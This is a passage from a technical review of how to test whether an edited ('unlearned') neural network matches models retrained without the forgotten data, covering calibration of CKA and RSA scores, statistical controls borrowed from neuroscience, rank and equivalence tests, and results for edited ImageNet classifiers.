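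A perfect match still scores 1, and anything within the normal range of shuffled scores becomes 0. In the Gaussian example with a true similarity of 0.5, the raw score is 0.946 and the average shuffled score is 0.891. Using that average for τ gives 0.055/0.109, or about 0.5, the true value. The actual τ is slightly higher than the average, so the calibrated score is slightly lower. Calibration also multiplies any noise in the raw score by 1/(1 − τ), here about nine, so it can't replace testing on more inputs.

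Shuffling takes little computation because it only reorders a table the evaluator already has. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. If the evaluator reports the highest score over many layers, they must apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and compute τ from the highest score in each shuffle.

Shuffling is a valid test only if the inputs are interchangeable, and photographs grouped into classes are not. In a mixed set of cats and trucks, an edited and a retrained model could score higher than the shuffled comparisons just because both separate animals from vehicles. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. Shuffling only within each class would test whether the models represent individual photographs similarly.

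Some measures need little correction. In their simulations, RSA on unrelated data stayed near zero at every width, while the baselines of CKA and Procrustes similarity rose. Another option is nearest-neighbour overlap, the average share of an input's *k* closest inputs that are the same in both models. For *n* inputs, its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) regardless of width, or 0.02 for ten neighbours among 500 inputs. But the score does depend on sample size. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept *k* at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. An evaluator comparing a small forget set with a large retain set should therefore keep *k*/*n* the same.

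### What changed after calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that capable networks converge on the same representation of the world even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models increases with their capability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and have more layers to search for a match.

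They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with captions, taking the highest score over all layers. For each measure, they computed the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF kernel CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes similarity (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
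| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry. The correlations for CKA and Procrustes similarity are still positive, so "weakened" seems a fairer description than "disappeared". Calibration called the trend into question, but every pair remained more similar than chance.

A separate test isolated the effect of width in real networks. Within two families of vision models whose members differed mainly in width, the threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88).

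### Effective dimension, not width

Shi and colleagues trace the baseline to a different quantity. They give an exact formula for the average linear CKA over all shuffles:

√(D_X × D_Y) / (*n* − 1)

D is the effective number of directions, given by Davari and colleagues' formula (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². For independent Gaussian activations, D is *d*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *d*), so the earlier formula gives *d*/(*n* + *d*) again. Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, which makes D smaller than it would be for independent Gaussian activations of the same width.

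The earlier example of a layer with one direction of variance 100 and fifty of variance 1 has a D of 2.2, although the layer needs at least 51 units. With 500 inputs, the shuffled baseline is 0.004, while the width formula gives 0.09. In a language model where one component holds 97% of the variance, D is about 1 and the baseline is almost zero however wide the layer is. The dominant component can still produce a score near 1 in such a model, so a low baseline doesn't make that score informative.

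Effective dimension (D) affects how edits score against a retrained model, even when all the models have the same width. Suppose the forget set has 100 records, the layer has 512 units and the retrained model's D is 20. An edit that replaces the forget-set activations with independent noise has a D of about 83 and an expected CKA of 0.41 with the retrained model. An edit that projects the same activations onto one random direction has a D of 1 and an expected CKA of 0.05. Neither edit resembles retraining, but the noisy one scores much higher. Each edited model therefore needs its own shuffled baseline.

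Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that matched best. If the threshold grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration can reverse the models' ranking.

Researchers measured rank correlations between CKA and model size in four families of language models. Calibrating the highest score changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

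This seems right, but it's not strong evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The result also depended on preprocessing. For BLOOMZ at mid-depth, the baseline-corrected correlation was 0.70 when extreme activations were clipped and −1.00 when they were not.

The papers also seem to disagree about debiased CKA. Its shuffled baseline is always zero, so calibration should hardly affect it, and its trends changed by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' experiments. But Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled all the model families, which may explain part of the difference. These results give evaluators of unlearning another reason to choose the layer in advance and calibrate only that layer.

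### Inputs that are already similar

Shuffling can't show whether the similarity between two models comes from their inputs. Two photographs of white cats on blue blankets have similar pixels, so even a random network will probably give them similar activations in its early layers. The same pairs of photographs will then be similar in two random networks. Shuffling removes this match, so the correctly matched score will be well above the baseline.

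Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used 20 CIFAR-10 photographs to demonstrate the problem. They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common. Using only 20 photographs probably also inflated the scores somewhat.

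Their correction removes the part of each model's table that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute a table of inner products between the raw inputs, K₀.
2. For each model's table K, find the multiple of K₀ that fits it best. The multiplier is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of K and K₀, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀.
3. Subtract that multiple from K.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from what remains, since a real table of inner products can't have them, and rescale it.
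5. Compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

For RSA, the procedure uses distances and skips the fourth step. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

Leaving aside the eigenvalue step, we can predict the effect from three cosines. If the two models' tables have a cosine of *s* with each other and of *a* and *b* with the input table, the corrected score is

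(*s* − *ab*) / √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

If all three cosines are 0.95, the corrected score is 0.49.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how they had made the random networks, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, corrected CKA identified at most 4%. They suggest that the trained networks may really have differed in those blocks, since one was trained on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. They also suggest that a simple subtraction may not capture how deep layers depend on pixels.

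The correction is therefore most useful in early layers, where a match is weak evidence of successful unlearning anyway. It can also remove too much, because a network may learn features that happen to follow pixel similarity between inputs. For late layers, it's probably better to report the uncorrected score alongside the CKA between the retrained model and the raw inputs. An edited model's score of 0.75 is weak evidence of shared learning if the raw pixels already score 0.70.

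### Untrained networks

A network's architecture also shapes its activations before any training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so even random filters preserve some of the image's layout. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) trained networks to imitate the activations of other networks and found that, on most tasks, untrained networks were easier to imitate than trained ones. An untrained network can pass on only the biases of its architecture, so these biases must produce a structure that other networks can easily match.

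Training doesn't always move a layer far from its random start. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, tracked CKA over 4,000 passes through the training data. In convolutional networks trained with the Adam optimiser, the first layer eventually resembled its untrained state more than its state at the best point earlier in training. This didn't happen with plain gradient descent or in vision transformers.

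Kornblith and colleagues found a much clearer separation between trained and untrained networks. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks. The result of comparing against untrained networks evidently depends on the layer, the optimiser and the inputs, so an evaluator can't rely on another paper's result.

The untrained networks should have the same architecture as the retrained model but new random weights. If they used the retrained model's own initial weights, their scores would reflect shared initialization as well as shared architecture. If untrained networks score 0.55 against the retrained model and the edited model scores 0.60, nearly all of the edited model's score could come from the architecture and the inputs.

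Gröger and colleagues also ran unrelated random networks on the same inputs, and the networks' calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The inputs were independent random numbers, which have little similarity structure for a network to preserve. Photographs have a lot, so this result is consistent with the 0.99 that Cui and colleagues found. A test on random inputs would therefore make an untrained control look safer than it is.

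### Controls to report with the main score

A second sample of inputs can show whether the score depends on a few unusual records or on the size of the sample. The forget set is fixed, but the evaluator can split it in half or use new examples of the same content. If the scores on forget records and new examples differ, memorisation is one possible reason. Comparing two retrained models on the same inputs shows how large a difference to expect without memorisation.

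If a score keeps falling as the evaluator adds inputs, it is probably still inflated. For example, with 512 units and a true similarity of 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives a score of 0.84 for 250 inputs, 0.75 for 500 and 0.67 for 1,000.

These controls show how high a score can be without shared learning. Each control should use the same layer and measure as the main comparison. The evaluator still needs the spread of scores between models retrained without the target content to know how high a successful edit should score.

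| Control | How to run it | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing | Shuffle one model's inputs at least 200 times, and also within classes if the set is mixed | Mistaking finite-sample inflation for similarity, or agreement about classes for agreement about individual records |
| Untrained network | Compare the retrained model with several networks that have the same architecture and new random weights | Crediting training with similarity that comes from the architecture |
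| Raw inputs | Compare the retrained model's layer with pixels, or with simple features of a text such as its length and word counts | Crediting the models with similarity that was already in the data |
| Second sample of inputs | Repeat the comparison on new inputs of the same kind, and at several sample sizes | Drawing a general conclusion from a few unusual inputs or from a sample that is too small |

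## Statistical tests, from neuroscience to edited models

Suppose an edited model has a CKA of 0.75 with a retrained model, and the controls show that little of this score comes from the inputs or the architecture. The evaluator still has to decide whether 0.75 is lower than another retrained model would score. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a computer model with brain recordings from a few people looking at a few dozen pictures, and have developed statistical tests for RSA to deal with it. Most parts of these tests have a counterpart in unlearning, but the most common test is of little use for judging an edited model.

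### Why pairwise distances are not independent

With 100 inputs, RSA compares 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 distances per model. These distances come from only 100 rows of activations, and each row affects 99 of them, so they can't be treated as 4,950 independent observations. If one input has unusual activations, all 99 of its distances will be unusual.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, calculated how strong this dependence is when the recorded activity is pure noise. The difference between photographs 1 and 2 and the difference between photographs 1 and 3 both contain the noise from photograph 1, so their correlation is 1/2. For squared differences, the correlation is 1/4. Distances that share no photograph are uncorrelated.

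Each of the 4,950 distances overlaps with 196 others. With a correlation of 1/4 between overlapping distances, the average of all 4,950 is only as precise as the average of 99 independent measurements.

The dependence can invalidate an ordinary significance test. Suppose some photographs lie farther from the centre than others in each model, so that each distance is roughly the sum of two numbers, one per photograph. If these numbers are unrelated in the two models, the correlation between the two lists of distances will typically be about 0.10 in either direction. With 4,950 supposedly independent observations, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is only 0.028 in either direction, so the test would give a false positive in about 78% of such cases.

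Ignoring the overlap also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. Diedrichsen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which ignoring it led to 3% to 12% fewer correct choices. They propose a cosine between distance tables that corrects for the overlap. If the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean ones and the noise is equal for all inputs, this score equals linear CKA. CKA therefore weights the distances sensibly, but a significance test still has to treat the inputs as the observations.

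### Shuffling labels

The usual solution is the Mantel test, which relies on the same kind of shuffling used to calibrate inflated scores. The researcher shuffles the inputs in one model's distance table many times, moving rows and columns together, and compares the real correlation with the correlations from the shuffled tables. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, for example, uses 1,000 shuffles to compare brain areas.

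Moving whole rows and columns preserves the dependence among distances, because an unusual photograph keeps all its unusual distances. Shuffling the 4,950 distances separately would destroy this dependence and make chance correlations look much smaller than they are.

The test works even with recordings from a single person, but it needs enough stimuli, because six can be shuffled into only 720 orders. Nili and colleagues require at least 20 in their software. They also warn against using the test to compare two candidate models. Shuffling simulates the case where neither model is related to the brain, but the null hypothesis for a comparison is that both models are equally good. The same objection applies to testing whether an edited model is closer to the retrained models than the original was.

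### Resampling people and stimuli together

A result can depend on which people took part and which stimuli they saw. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on a smaller random selection. With 40 simulated people, tests that allowed only for differences between people wrongly declared one model better in up to 60% of experiments. The selected stimuli happened to favour one model, and adding more people only made the estimate of that chance advantage more precise.

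Researchers use a bootstrap to allow for both sources of chance. They resample the people and stimuli with replacement and see how much the result varies. Some stimuli appear twice in a sample, and the distance between the two copies is zero in every model, so Schütt and colleagues leave those entries out.

Resampling people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty because it counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose differences between people contribute a variance of 4, differences between stimuli 3, and noise 1, for a true total of 8. Resampling only people gives 4 + 1 = 5, and resampling only stimuli gives 3 + 1 = 4. Resampling both gives 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Schütt and colleagues recover the true total by doubling the sum of the two separate estimates and subtracting the joint one, which gives 2 × (5 + 4) − 10 = 8. In their simulations, this correction was accurate with at least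 20 people and 40 stimuli.

### Cross-validated distances

Brain recordings are noisy, so the measured distance between two identical responses will be greater than zero. This error can vary between pairs of responses. If a scanner records the responses to two stimuli close together in time, their noise may be similar, and the responses will seem more alike than they are.

Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings that contained only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring stimuli. They compared two models that grouped the stimuli differently. About 77% of the time, the standard method chose the model that grouped neighbours together, although neither model was right.

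Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher measures the difference between the responses to two stimuli in two separate recordings, multiplies the two differences unit by unit and adds up the products. Independent noise averages out to zero, so stimuli with identical true responses have an expected distance of zero. With this method, each model won half of the simulated comparisons. However, cross-validated distances have greater variance. For two stimuli with the same true response, the variance is twice as high with two recordings, but only a third higher with four.

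### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of the brain can't match every person's data exactly, because people differ and recordings are noisy. A noise ceiling estimates how well a perfect model would do. Nili and colleagues calculate a range:

- For the lower end, they correlate each person's distance table with the average of everyone else's.
- For the upper end, they correlate each person's table with the average of all the tables, including that person's own.

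Suppose ten people's tables all have a correlation of 0.80 with one another. The average of nine tables is less noisy than any single one, so it has a correlation of 0.88 with the tenth person's. Including that person in the average raises the correlation to 0.91. The ceiling is therefore between 0.88 and 0.91.

*Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* uses the ceiling only as a descriptive benchmark, whereas Schütt and colleagues test whether a model falls significantly below its lower end. If the model doesn't, they conclude that the data can't reject it, not that it is correct, and that finding any remaining faults would take more data.

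### What carries over to edited models

| In neuroscience | In a test of unlearning | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A training run | Runs need different seeds to be independent |
| A stimulus | An input | The forget set may be all the inputs of interest, not a sample |
| Repeated recordings | Several prompts about one fact, or several photographs of one class | A single input needs no repeats, since a network normally gives the same activations each time |
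| A noise ceiling | The average similarity among retrained models | A perfect edit should score about this much, and could score more |
| A candidate model | The edited model | The edited model has random variation of its own |

The training run is the unit of replication. Running 10,000 photographs through one retrained model measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much another retrained model would differ. Repeating an edit five times on the same original model also gives fewer than five independent results, because all five edited models inherit the same starting weights.

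Whether to resample the inputs depends on whether the claim extends beyond them. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that covered all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to. A deletion request is similar if the forget set contains every record that must be deleted. But if the claim is that the edited model treats cats in general as a retrained model would, the cat photographs used in the test are a sample, and the evaluator should resample them.

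Cross-validated distances are useful when activations are averaged over prompts, though they are unnecessary for single inputs. If an evaluator averages over five prompts for each forgotten fact and fifty for each retained fact, variation between prompts adds ten times as much to the squared distance between two forgotten facts as to the distance between two retained ones. A cross-validated distance removes this bias by taking the inner product of two estimates of the difference between the facts, each computed from different prompts.

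Noise ceilings need the most care. A brain model is supposed to capture what people have in common, without any individual's quirks. In the example with correlations of 0.80, such a model would have a correlation of 0.89 with each person. A perfectly edited model would have quirks of its own, like an eleventh person, so its expected similarity to each retrained model is only 0.80. An evaluator who used the neuroscience formula would get a ceiling of 0.88 to 0.91 and reject a perfect edit. It's safer to use the average similarity between pairs of retrained models as the target.

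Comparing models to a single target can also hide differences in which dimensions match. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans of eight people who viewed the same 515 images. They measured how well predictions from one person's brain covered the reproducible dimensions of another's. Coverage was 0.96 for the most reproducible dimension and 0.87 for the top ten together. Some trained and untrained image networks predicted brain responses about equally well but covered different dimensions. An edited model could likewise have the same average similarity as a retrained model but match along different dimensions.

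### Why rejecting "no relation" is not enough

The Mantel test checks whether two representations are related at all. Schütt and colleagues call a test against chance a low bar, because physically similar stimuli tend to have similar representations in almost any system. The bar is even lower for an edited model and a retrained one, since they have the same architecture and nearly the same training data.

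Even an edit that did nothing would pass a significance test based on shuffling, because the CKA between Yong and colleagues' unedited CIFAR-10 model and the retrained models was far above what shuffled photographs would give. Shuffling is still useful for correcting inflated scores, but a significant result is not evidence that an edit worked.

Two other questions are more useful, and they need separate tests. The first is whether the edited model falls outside the spread among retrained models, which would be evidence against the edit. The second is whether it lies within a stated margin of the retrained models, which would be evidence for the edit.

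The evaluator can also test a more modest claim, that the edit brought the model closer to the retrained ones. For each retrained model, the evaluator subtracts its similarity to the original model from its similarity to the edited one. If the edit made no difference, each result would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the probability of five positive results out of five would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Five retrained models can therefore be enough. The signed-rank test, which Nili and colleagues use when they have at least 12 people, is similar but also accounts for the size of each difference.

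### A rank test against retrained models

To test whether an edited model falls outside the spread, the evaluator can put it in a pool with *k* retrained models:

1. Compute the similarity between every two models in the pool.
2. Average each model's similarity to the *k* others.
3. Rank the *k* + 1 averages from lowest to highest. The p-value is the edited model's rank divided by *k* + 1.

Here is an invented example with three retrained models:

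| | A | B | C | Edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained A | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.777 |
| Retrained B | 0.80 | – | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.770 |
| Retrained C | 0.82 | 0.78 | – | 0.72 | 0.773 |
| Edited | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | – | 0.720 |

The edited model has the lowest average. But if it were another retrained model, it would still rank lowest a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25.

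With *k* retrained models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*k* + 1). Ten retrained models can give at best 1/11, or 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. A test for unusually high as well as unusually low similarity would need 39. The p-value depends on the edited model's rank, not on the size of the difference. With ten retrained models, the badly damaged UNSIR model, whose CKA was 0.017, would get the same 0.09 as a model that scored just below the lowest retrained model.

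The test depends on exchangeability. If the edit were perfect, swapping the edited model with any of the retrained ones should leave the probabilities of all possible results unchanged. Several common practices violate this assumption:

- The developer tunes the edit against the same retrained models that the evaluator uses in the test.
- The original has the same seed as one of the retrained models, which makes the edited model unusually similar to that one.
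- The retrained models all start from one checkpoint, but the original started from different weights.
- The retraining recipe differs from the original's, for example in the number of weight updates.

Step 2 includes the edited model when averaging a retrained model's similarities. Leaving it out would treat the edited model differently from the others, so the p-value would no longer be exact, though the effect is usually small.

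An evaluator who can't train nineteen models has two main alternatives. One is to assume that the retrained models' averages follow a normal distribution. With ten retrained models, an edited model is then significantly low at the 5% level if it falls more than about 1.9 standard deviations below their mean. This test uses the size of the difference, but ten models are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, especially in the tails.

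The other option is to edit several originals. Suppose the evaluator trains four originals and four retrained models, all with different seeds, and edits each original. If the edits are perfect, the four edited models and the four retrained ones are exchangeable. The test statistic is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average between them. There are 35 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. This takes eight training runs, compared with twenty for one original and nineteen retrained models. It also tests the editing method, not just one edited model, as a benchmark is usually meant to do.

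Neuroscientists use the same kind of shuffle on tables whose rows and columns both represent people. For example, *Onscreen presence of instructors in video lectures affects learners' neural synchrony* shuffles people's labels 10,000 times to test whether people with similar scores on tests and questionnaires also have similar brain responses.

### Showing that two models match

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the edited model matches models retrained without the target content. With only two retrained models, the smallest possible p-value in the rank test is 1/3, so no edit could fail at the 5% level. If evaluators counted a non-significant difference as a match, they would have a reason to retrain as few models as possible.

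Having many retrained models creates the opposite problem. A test with enough models will detect even a trivial difference, because almost no practical edit produces exactly the same distribution of models as retraining.

Equivalence testing avoids both problems. Drug regulators use it to decide whether the body absorbs a generic medicine similarly enough to the original. The evaluator first states the largest acceptable difference. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the edit passes only if there is strong enough evidence against that assumption. Having too little data therefore makes the edit more likely to fail.

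For an edited model, a natural quantity is the shortfall, which is the average similarity between retrained models minus the edited model's average similarity to them. CKA has no standard margin, but the evaluator can base one on the gap the edit was supposed to close. In Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a retrained model scored 0.80 against the other retrained models and the original model scored 0.58, a gap of 0.22. If the edit has to close at least 90% of that gap, the margin is the remaining 10%, or 0.022.

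The evaluator then needs a standard error for the shortfall. One method is to recompute the shortfall with each retrained model left out in turn, which gives *k* values. The standard error is the square root of (*k* − 1)/*k* times the sum of these values' squared deviations from their mean. This method treats models as the units, so it accounts for each model appearing in many pairs.

Suppose there are ten retrained models and the estimated shortfall is 0.010. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

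| Standard error | 95% upper limit for the shortfall | Conclusion with a margin of 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.016 | Equivalent within the margin, although there is a detectable difference |
| 0.006 | 0.021 | Equivalent within the margin, with no detectable difference |
| 0.010 | 0.028 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |

Under an ordinary test, the edit with a standard error of 0.003 would fail and the one with 0.010 would pass. The equivalence test reverses these results, which seems right because only the more precise estimate rules out a large shortfall.

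Statistics alone can't determine the margin, because choosing it requires a judgement about what the edit is for. A margin based on the gap also assumes that closing 90% of the gap removes about 90% of what matters, which may be false if the target content lies in low-variance directions. Models that are equivalent on one measure may still differ on others.

### An interval built from ten retrained models

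Yong and colleagues use a procedure that comes closer to the right question than the comparisons with a single retrained model in much of the unlearning literature. It has four steps:

1. Train ten models without the forget set, using different seeds.
2. Compute each score for the pairs of retrained models, of which there are 45, and use the results to construct an interval for normal variation. For forget-set CKA, the interval runs from 0.777 to 0.836.
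3. Draw model identities at random with replacement, 10,000 times. For each model under test, record its outside rate, the percentage of resamplings in which it falls outside the interval.
4. Give one of three verdicts. An outside rate of at least 95% means "detected", at most 5% means "no signature", and anything in between means "inconclusive".

They apply this to six scores. Two are the CKA on the forget set and on the retain set. Another two measure, for each set, whether the edit shifted the average activations in the same direction as retraining did. The last two are the CKA for two parts of the forget-set activations, one along that direction and one at right angles to it.

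A model outside the interval is inconsistent with retraining on that score, and nearly all the edited models fell outside it. For a model inside the interval, Yong and colleagues conclude only that the score detected nothing, and they say explicitly that this doesn't certify forgetting. This is the correct reading of a test for differences. To show a match, they would need to set a margin for how large a difference still counts as one.

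Resampling models instead of pairs is also the right choice because the 45 pairs depend on one another. Each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual retrained model will lower nine scores. In the extreme case, a pair's score is just the sum of two numbers, one for each model. Two pairs that share a model then have a correlation of 1/2, and the average of all 45 scores is only as precise as the average of five independent scores. Treating the pairs as independent would make that average look three times as precise as it is.

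The 10,000 resamplings don't add any models either. Drawing ten times with replacement from ten models gives about 6.5 different models on average, so each resampling covers a smaller range of variation than the full set. Schütt and colleagues point out a related weakness of bootstrap tests with few observations. If five people's data all have a positive relation to a model, every resampled average is also positive, and the test gives a significant result however strict the threshold.

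This is why the outside rate isn't a p-value. It measures how consistently a model falls outside the interval as the reference set changes, not the probability that a new retrained model would fall outside. An evaluator needs that probability to control false alarms. Even an outside rate of 100% is compatible with a rank-test p-value of 0.09.

Yong and colleagues also don't specify how they set the ends of the interval. It could cover most of the pair scores, which would show how much retrained models vary. It could instead be a confidence interval for the average pair score, which is much narrower and keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds models, so a good retrained model could easily fall outside it.

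They checked the procedure on one retrained model held out of the reference set. Its outside rate was below 2% on five of the six scores. On the sixth, the direction of the shift on the forget set, the rate was 18%, which made that verdict inconclusive. This is reassuring, but one model is little evidence of how often the procedure raises false alarms. They could have tested all ten reference models without any extra training by leaving out each one in turn and building the interval from the other nine.

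The starting weights may also have narrowed the interval. Yong and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 for 30 passes over the data. If all the retrained models began from the same pretrained weights, the interval reflects the variation among models with that start, which is probably smaller than the variation among models started from different random weights. The comparison is still fair if the original model also began from the pretrained weights.

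None of these problems is likely to change their main conclusions, because most of the differences are large. For example, the unedited original's forget-set CKA was about 0.20 below the lower end of the interval. The problems matter more in close cases, such as an edited model that scores 0.77.

More reference models would help with those, and training them takes little computation in this setting. All ten took just under one hour on a single A100, a common data-centre processor. Nineteen would have taken less than two hours and allowed a rank test at the 5% level.

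### Several layers and measures

Testing six scores raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing several layers does. If the scores were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfect edit would fail at least one 26% of the time. But the six that Yong and colleagues use are far from independent. For example, the CKA at right angles to the retraining direction has almost the same interval as ordinary forget-set CKA. Failing all six is therefore weaker evidence than failing six independent tests would be, and Yong and colleagues don't mention any correction for multiple tests.

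Neuroscientists often test many models or brain regions at once. Nili and colleagues by default control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This suits a search through many brain regions, where a few false alarms are acceptable. If one false alarm is enough to reject a good edit, the evaluator should instead control the chance of any false alarm.

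The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this works badly with the rank test. With six scores, each p-value would have to be below 0.0083, which requires 119 retrained models. A better method uses the same pool of models for all the scores at once:

1. For each layer and measure, compute every model's average similarity to the others in the pool.
2. Subtract the pool's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that all the scores are on the same scale.
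3. Take each model's lowest score over all the layers and measures.
4. Rank the models by that lowest score.

A perfect edit has a 1 in 20 chance of coming last among twenty models, however many layers the evaluator includes, so nineteen retrained models are still enough. But real differences are harder to detect when the evaluator adds uninformative layers, because every model then has more chances to get a low score.

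Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, as do neighbouring moments in a brain recording. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of action-related features underlying action recognition* uses this similarity by grouping consecutive significant time points into clusters and comparing each cluster's total with the largest totals in 10,000 randomisations. An evaluator could do the same with consecutive layers, as long as the randomisation shuffles whole models and keeps each model's layers together.

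Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the claim is that the edited model matches at every layer. The model then has to pass every test, and the chance of wrongly passing all of them is no greater than the chance of wrongly passing one. But an evaluator who tests twelve layers and finds equivalence at two can't claim a match based on those two unless the plan named them in advance.

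### Fixing the analysis in advance

These calculations assume that the evaluator didn't choose the analysis after seeing which one gave the preferred answer. Before computing any scores for the edited models, the evaluator should write down:

- the retraining recipe, the number of retrained models and their seeds
- the inputs, including any rule for leaving out extreme activations
- the layer, the pooling method and the similarity measure
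- whether the aim is to detect a difference or to show equivalence, and the margin if it is equivalence
- the statistical test, its significance level and the correction for several layers or measures

Some choices can be justified without relying on the results. Yong and colleagues use the last hidden layer because the classifier takes its input directly from it. They also looked at three earlier layers, where even the unedited original had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model. They describe that comparison as qualitative because it used only one reference.

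Other choices need data. For example, an evaluator may not know which layer separates the original model from the retrained ones until they have trained a few. They can choose the layer using a small pilot set of retrained models, then use new ones for the test. They can also run the whole analysis on the unedited original, which should fail, and on a spare retrained model, which should usually pass. If either result is wrong, they can fix the analysis before seeing any edited model's scores.

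Ranking edits by similarity doesn't replace a statistical test. *AI Engram* reports that, of the edits it compares, its own comes closest to the retrained model on a plot of CKA scores. But the best of several edits can still fall well outside the range of retrained models.

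## What whole-layer comparisons found in image classifiers

Several groups have used CKA on a late layer to check whether edited image classifiers match retrained ones. Kim and colleagues worked at the largest scale but had only one retrained model, while Yong and colleagues used a small benchmark and ten retrained models. Both concluded that an edit can look successful when judged by the model's answers even though the model's features differ from those of a retrained model. Yong and colleagues provide better support for this conclusion because their ten retrained models show how closely a good edit should match.

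### Removing 100 ImageNet classes

Kim and colleagues used nine methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They recorded each edited model's features just before the class scores and computed their CKA with the retrained model's features. The inputs came from three other datasets: Office-Home, CUB (photographs of 200 bird species) and DomainNet-126 (photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art of 126 kinds of object). The CKA values therefore measure how closely the edited model's general features match the retrained model's, not how the edited model processes the forgotten images.

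| Model | CKA on Office-Home (×100) | CKA on CUB (×100) | CKA on DomainNet (×100) | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 89.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 91.6 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 1.0% | 79.5% |
| DUCK | 90.7 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 0.9% | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.6 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 9.9% | 79.5% |
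| Contrastive unlearning | 85.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 2.1% | 73.9% |
| SCAR | 74.2 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 4.2% | 80.5% |
| SCRUB | 68.9 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 1.1% | 67.3% |
| SalUn | 9.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10.4% | 19.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.3% | 14.3% |

The unedited original is already very similar to the retrained model, and only two edits, pseudo-labelling and DUCK, brought it closer on all three datasets, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to label each forget image as the retained class to which the original model assigns the highest probability. DUCK moves each forget image's features towards the average features of the nearest wrong class.

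The model edited with SCAR is as accurate as the original on the retained classes, but its features are much farther from the retrained model's than the original's are. SCAR evidently changed the features a great deal.

The last three methods destroyed the network. Kim and colleagues blame the instability of methods like gradient ascent, which increase an error that has no upper limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on random labels doesn't increase an unbounded error and still destroyed the network. Pseudo-labelling differs from random labelling mainly in choosing plausible labels, and its CKA on Office-Home was 91.6, compared with 6.3 for random labels. Random labels and SalUn had both done well on output measures when the task was to forget part of CIFAR-10, so success on a small benchmark was a poor guide to performance on ImageNet.

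As Kim and colleagues added more noise to pseudo-labelling, the edited model's similarity to both the original and the retrained model eventually collapsed, as did the usefulness of its features. Low similarity to the original was again a sign of damage rather than forgetting.

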